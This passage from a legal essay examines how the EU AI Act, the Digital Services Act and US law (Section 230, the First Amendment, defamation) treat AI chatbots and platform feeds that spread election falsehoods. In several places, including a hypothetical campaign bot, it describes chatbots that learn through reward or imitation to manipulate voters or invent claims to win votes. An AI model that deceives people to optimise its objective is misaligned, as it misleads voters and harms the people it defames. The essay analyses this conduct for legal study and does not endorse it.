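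Slow changes in opinion are harder to bring under the law. Franklin and colleagues urged legislators to cover preferences as well as behaviour, because a system could change what people want long before they act on it. The final text refers only to behaviour and decisions. The guidelines mention the formation of opinions and beliefs, but an authority would still have to show a link between a feed that gradually made someone more partisan and a decision she would not otherwise have taken.

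The fourth condition, significant harm, is the biggest obstacle to applying the ban in politics. The guidelines define this harm in terms of physical or psychological health and financial or economic interests. Broader harm to society may add to these in some cases, but the guidelines do not list a vote cast on false information as a harm. Under the guidelines, authorities should also interpret the bans narrowly, because breaches carry the highest fines in the Act.

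The guidelines do list elections, in a passage on chatbot errors, among the "sensitive contexts" in which serious harm is likely. An authority could cite that passage to argue that misleading voters is serious enough to fall under the ban. But the definition of harm seems the stronger guide, so a lie that only changes votes is probably not covered.

An earlier section imagined that the hospital claim also frightened patients into cancelling appointments. If some of them became seriously ill as a result, the claim would have distorted a decision that led to significant physical harm. The campaign could then be liable for these illnesses, even though it might not be liable for the effect on the election. The authority would also consider whether the campaign could have foreseen the harm and what it did to prevent it.

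Even outside politics, harm may be difficult to establish. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, expects this problem with therapeutic chatbots, whose advice may worsen a user's mental health over many conversations that each seem harmless.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. National authorities enforce the ban, and anyone can complain to them. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this enforcement system highly fragmented, and two countries could treat the same chatbot differently, at least at first.

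### Can a chatbot without intent break the ban?

A chatbot can learn to manipulate without anyone wanting it to, yet the words "purposefully manipulative" seem to require that somebody has a purpose. Franklin and colleagues therefore defined purpose through behaviour. They adopted Ashton's test, under which a system aims at an outcome if it could have acted otherwise, can recognise the outcome, predicts that its action will produce it, and would benefit from it.

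Krook discusses the more traditional solution of deriving the system's intent from the people behind it. Sometimes a designer states the intention openly, as when the maker of the companion app Replika promises users an emotional connection. Krook also applies oblique intent, described earlier, to designers. On that view, a developer who rewards a chatbot for winning votes, knowing that this will probably lead it to lie, intends the lies too.

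Krook also argues that the Act treats a foreseeable outcome as an intended one, which he calls circular. His argument relies partly on the European Parliament's 2023 draft. In the final text, "objective" and "effect" are alternatives, so the circularity largely disappears because a foreseeable outcome doesn't have to be treated as intended.

The guidelines state that the ban can cover systems that manipulate people "without any human intending them to do so". They say this can happen through imitation or reward, the same two routes that Carroll and colleagues give. The objective may even be an implicit one that the system itself pursues. The duties and fines still fall on the provider and deployer, so the chatbot does not become a defendant.

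The guidelines exclude manipulation that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is likely. The earlier test of whether a bot would drop the hospital claim once it stopped winning votes therefore matters legally. If it would, the bot chose the claim for its effect, which is difficult to call incidental. If the claim came from misreading the voting record, it looks more like a hallucination, meaning an unintended false statement by a chatbot.

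Hallucinations may also fall outside the ban, but only if the system comes with user warnings and safeguards and is neither intended for nor deployed in a sensitive context. A company that offers a general-purpose assistant with clear warnings might meet these terms, but a campaign that deploys a bot to persuade voters could hardly do so, since elections are one example of a sensitive context.

The better reading is that a chatbot can meet the technique condition without human intent. The text refers to effects, and requiring intent would reward companies for not checking what their systems had learned. But guidelines do not bind courts, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

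By contrast, a Texas law that took effect in January 2026 bans developing or deploying AI systems with the intent to incite self-harm, violence or crime. The ban would not clearly cover a system that learned to incite them by itself.

### What platforms owe in the European Union

The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess, at least once a year, "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on civic discourse and elections. They must consider how their recommender systems contribute and whether outsiders are exploiting the service, for example with coordinated accounts. They must also take reasonable and proportionate steps to reduce the risks.

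These duties apply whether a feed favours one side because of its owner's politics or because that side draws more replies. The Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking them intentionally or negligently. The Act also weakens the excuse of ignorance discussed in the previous section, because a company that avoids testing its ranking may already have broken its duty to assess the risks.

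Under the DSA, a platform that hosts content is not liable for illegal material until it knows about it, and a false statement about a candidate's record may not be illegal. The DSA's risk duties concern the design of the whole service, so one rumour in one town would rarely show a breach.

The Commission opened proceedings against X in December 2023. In January 2025, it asked for internal documents on the recommender system and recent changes to it, and ordered X to preserve records of future changes. Those records could supply much of the evidence researchers lack to separate Elon Musk's interference from engagement optimisation. Unlike the French criminal investigation, the EU case does not require proof that a person committed a crime.

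In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for the misleading design of its paid blue tick, an inadequate archive of advertisements, and obstacles to researchers' access to data. The decision did not establish that the feed was politically biased. In January 2026, the Commission extended its investigation of X's recommender to cover the move to a system based on Grok, and opened another investigation into the risks from Grok itself.

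The European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024, less than two weeks after Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the presidential election. They concern TikTok's recommender system, especially its exposure to coordinated manipulation, and TikTok's handling of political advertising and paid political content. The Commission accepted commitments from TikTok on its advertising archive in December 2025 and published preliminary findings on addictive design in February 2026, but neither step resolved the election case. The legal question is whether TikTok properly assessed and reduced the risk, so the Commission could find a breach without showing who sponsored Călin Georgescu's campaign or how many votes it won.

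### What protects platforms in the United States

No American law imposes a comparable duty. Section 230, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information someone else provided. The protection can apply even if the service knew a post was false. It does not cover content the service helped create.

Relatives of a man killed in a terrorist attack in Istanbul sued platforms for helping Islamic State by recommending its material. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (May 2023), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. Aiding and abetting requires conscious and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing, and the Court found that the platforms' ranking was "agnostic as to the nature of the content". The same reasoning would help the operator of a feed that promotes whatever draws replies, including political lies.

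Evidence of deliberate favouritism could weaken that defence. If managers knew that a campaign was breaking the law and raised its posts to help it, the ranking would no longer be content-neutral. But the claimant would still have to show that the platform had assisted an unlawful act, and false political claims are often lawful.

In August 2024, *Anderson v. TikTok* limited the protection that Section 230 gives platforms in part of the country. A ten-year-old girl had died after TikTok's feed showed her a video of a "blackout challenge", in which people choke themselves. The federal appeals court for the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and New Jersey, held that recommending the video was TikTok's own speech. Section 230 protects a platform only from liability for other people's speech, so it did not block the claim over her death. The court suggested that the result might have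 been different if the girl had found the video by searching for it.

Another appeals court, the Fourth Circuit, disagreed in February 2025. In *M.P. v. Meta*, the daughter of a man murdered in the 2015 Charleston church shooting argued that Facebook's ranking had helped radicalise the killer. The court held that arranging other people's posts is part of publishing them, so Section 230 applied. This reading fits the statute better, since a publisher's ordinary work includes choosing what to print and where to put it. Until the Supreme Court or Congress settles the matter, a platform's immunity may depend on where the plaintiff sues.

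### When ranking counts as speech

The *Anderson* court relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a July 2024 Supreme Court decision on Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Court returned both cases to the lower courts, but a majority explained that a platform expresses itself when it compiles and moderates a feed according to its own standards. The First Amendment therefore limits how far a state can force a platform to change the mix of political views in its feed.

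The majority expressly left open the question of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour and apply no standards of the platform's own. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined the majority, also considered an owner who "hand[s] the reins to an AI tool" and tells it to remove hateful posts. If a language model then determines what is hateful, she thought it unclear whether any person with free-speech rights has made the expressive choice.

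Her question resembles the problem of the delegated claim. A platform owner who writes a rule against posts from one party has made a political choice. If he only instructs a model to keep users interested, he has set the objective, but the model determines which views to promote. The more judgement he leaves to the system, the weaker his argument that the feed expresses his opinions.

In American law, proof that an owner deliberately biased a feed can help him. If Musk ordered X's ranking to favour conservatives, he could defend it as X's editorial opinion, much as a newspaper can defend its choice of front-page stories. That defence would be weaker if the bias arose only because the system ranked posts by predicted engagement. In the EU, the same order would count against him, because it would help to show that X had broken its duties intentionally.

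Under *Anderson*, if the feed is the platform's own expression, the platform may lose Section 230 immunity for what it recommends. Platforms would like to argue that ranking is their own speech when a state regulates it and other people's speech when a victim sues. Critics consider these positions inconsistent, but platforms can reply that they are compatible because Section 230 protects publishers, who also have free-speech rights.

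Losing immunity would not by itself make a platform liable. A claimant would still have to prove a legal wrong, and the First Amendment would protect much of the content now treated as the platform's own speech. In July 2025, a New York appeals court dismissed claims against platforms over the 2022 racist mass shooting in Buffalo. It reasoned that Section 230 protected the platforms if the ranking was not their speech, and the First Amendment protected them if it was. The dissenting judges would have treated the feeds as potentially defective products, which would shift attention from the content of the posts to the design of the feeds.

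### One invented claim under two legal systems

Suppose a campaign for a national legislature deploys a bot it trained to win votes. The bot invents a claim that the rival candidate voted to close a hospital, and nobody at the campaign reads the claim. A supporter who believes it posts it on a large platform. The platform's feed, which ranks posts by predicted replies, shows it to a million people.

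| Actor | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Must identify itself as sponsor; the AI Act's ban probably fails on harm; national law may allow a court order or damages | The FEC's rule and most deepfake laws do not apply; defamation requires knowledge or recklessness |
| Developer of the model | Must guard against foreseeable manipulation; a breach of the ban still requires significant harm | Section 230 may not protect text that its model wrote, but a claimant must still prove fault |
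| Supporter | Usually outside the advertising rules and the AI Act; national defamation law may apply | Not liable for defamation without knowledge or recklessness |
| Platform | Liable for illegal content only after it knows; a fine would require a wider failure to manage risk | Section 230 in most courts, with the First Amendment as a second defence |

The candidate's best legal claim in the United States is against the campaign. Under *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), she must prove that the campaign knew the statement about her was false or acted with reckless disregard for the truth. Carelessness is not enough for recklessness, which requires that the campaign had serious doubts about the statement. A campaign that never saw the statement can deny having had such doubts. But the Supreme Court has treated deliberately avoiding the truth as evidence of recklessness, so a campaign that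 knew its bot often invented facts and chose not to check might lose.

Her position improves once she tells the campaign that the claim is false, because each later repetition would be a new publication by a campaign that had reason to doubt it. But voters may have cast their ballots by then.

In much of Europe, she could go to court without proving anyone's state of mind. Under German law, for example, a court can order someone to stop repeating a false factual claim even if that person was not at fault. A Hamburg court issued such an order against xAI in September 2025, after Grok falsely stated that the campaign group Campact received taxpayers' money. The order applied to xAI even though a machine had written the claim.

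France also has an emergency procedure for the three months before national elections. Within 48 hours, a judge can order measures against a plainly false claim, but only if its spread is deliberate, artificial or automated, and massive. Claims spread by a vote-seeking bot would often meet the automation and scale conditions, but the campaign would dispute that the spread was deliberate. In 2019, a Paris court refused to order the removal of a misleading post by the interior minister about protesters at a hospital, partly because there was no evidence of artificial spread.

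In a variation of this case, the bot is a general-purpose assistant, and an ordinary user asks it about the candidate. The assistant gets the candidate's voting record wrong, the user posts its answer in good faith, and the platform's feed amplifies the post. There is no sponsor to disclose. The assistant's provider has warned users about errors, built safeguards and not offered the product as an election tool, so the false answer may fall outside the AI Act's ban. The user has expressed a personal opinion, and the platform has assessed the general risk of election falsehoods and taken reasonable measures.

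In the EU, then, nobody may have broken the AI Act, the advertising regulation or the DSA. A national court might still order the claim's removal, but probably nobody would pay a fine. In the United States, the candidate would be even less likely to succeed. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, decided in May 2025, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's lawsuit over an accusation of embezzlement that ChatGPT had invented. The court cited OpenAI's warnings about errors and found no proof of negligence or of the higher degree of fault that public figures must prove.

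This is a legal version of the responsibility gap, although it has a different cause. The law leaves many honest mistakes about politics unpunished, with or without AI. But an AI assistant can give the same wrong answer to thousands of people, and a feed can spread it further before anyone has the knowledge that the law requires.

### Free speech and the limits of liability

Closing that gap could do more harm than leaving it open, because a rule against false political claims gives an official or a judge the power to decide what is true during an election. Several justices warned about such a power in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), when the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals. They preferred to let other speakers rebut the lie.

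That remedy works poorly when a chatbot makes false claims in private conversations, because the rival does not know what to answer. Short of a ban, a law could require campaigns to keep their chatbots' logs, or to give rivals a sample of the conversations, without deciding which messages are true. The law would need to protect voters' privacy, and American courts might still object to the burden on speech.

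European human rights law also protects people who pass on doubtful information. In *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005), a lawyer had distributed a forged newspaper report before an election, claiming that the president had died. The European Court of Human Rights found that his conviction violated freedom of expression, noting that he had not produced the report and had doubts about it. Punishing every user who shares an invented claim would be open to the same objection, which is one reason to focus on the organisation that deployed the bot.

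Disclosure rules are easier to defend because they don't restrict what the message says. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure requirements for sponsors of election advertising in *Citizens United* (2010), the same decision that freed companies to spend on elections. But in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) it had protected a woman who handed out anonymous leaflets against a school tax. The EU's rules partly address that concern for anonymous speech by exempting personal opinions, which protects individual pamphleteers while still requiring parties to put their names on their advertisements.

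Critics of the DSA argue that even a duty to "reduce risk" leads platforms to remove lawful opinions, because a company can face a large fine for doing too little. But the Act also requires platforms to assess risks to freedom of expression, and some remedies do not target opinions. A platform could give replies less weight when ranking all posts, or limit coordinated accounts whichever party they support. These changes still affect who gets heard, so the Commission should have to explain why it considers a particular ranking inadequate and let courts examine the evidence.

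Liability based only on effects would also threaten honest campaigns, because good arguments change votes too. The most persuasive honest campaign would be at the greatest risk of liability. The AI Act avoids this by also requiring a manipulative technique and significant harm, but it therefore misses most political lies. A narrower rule for campaigns could instead penalise a failure to test a bot, keep its logs or correct a falsehood after notice. An authority could prove such a failure without establishing what anyone intended or judging which side deserved to win.
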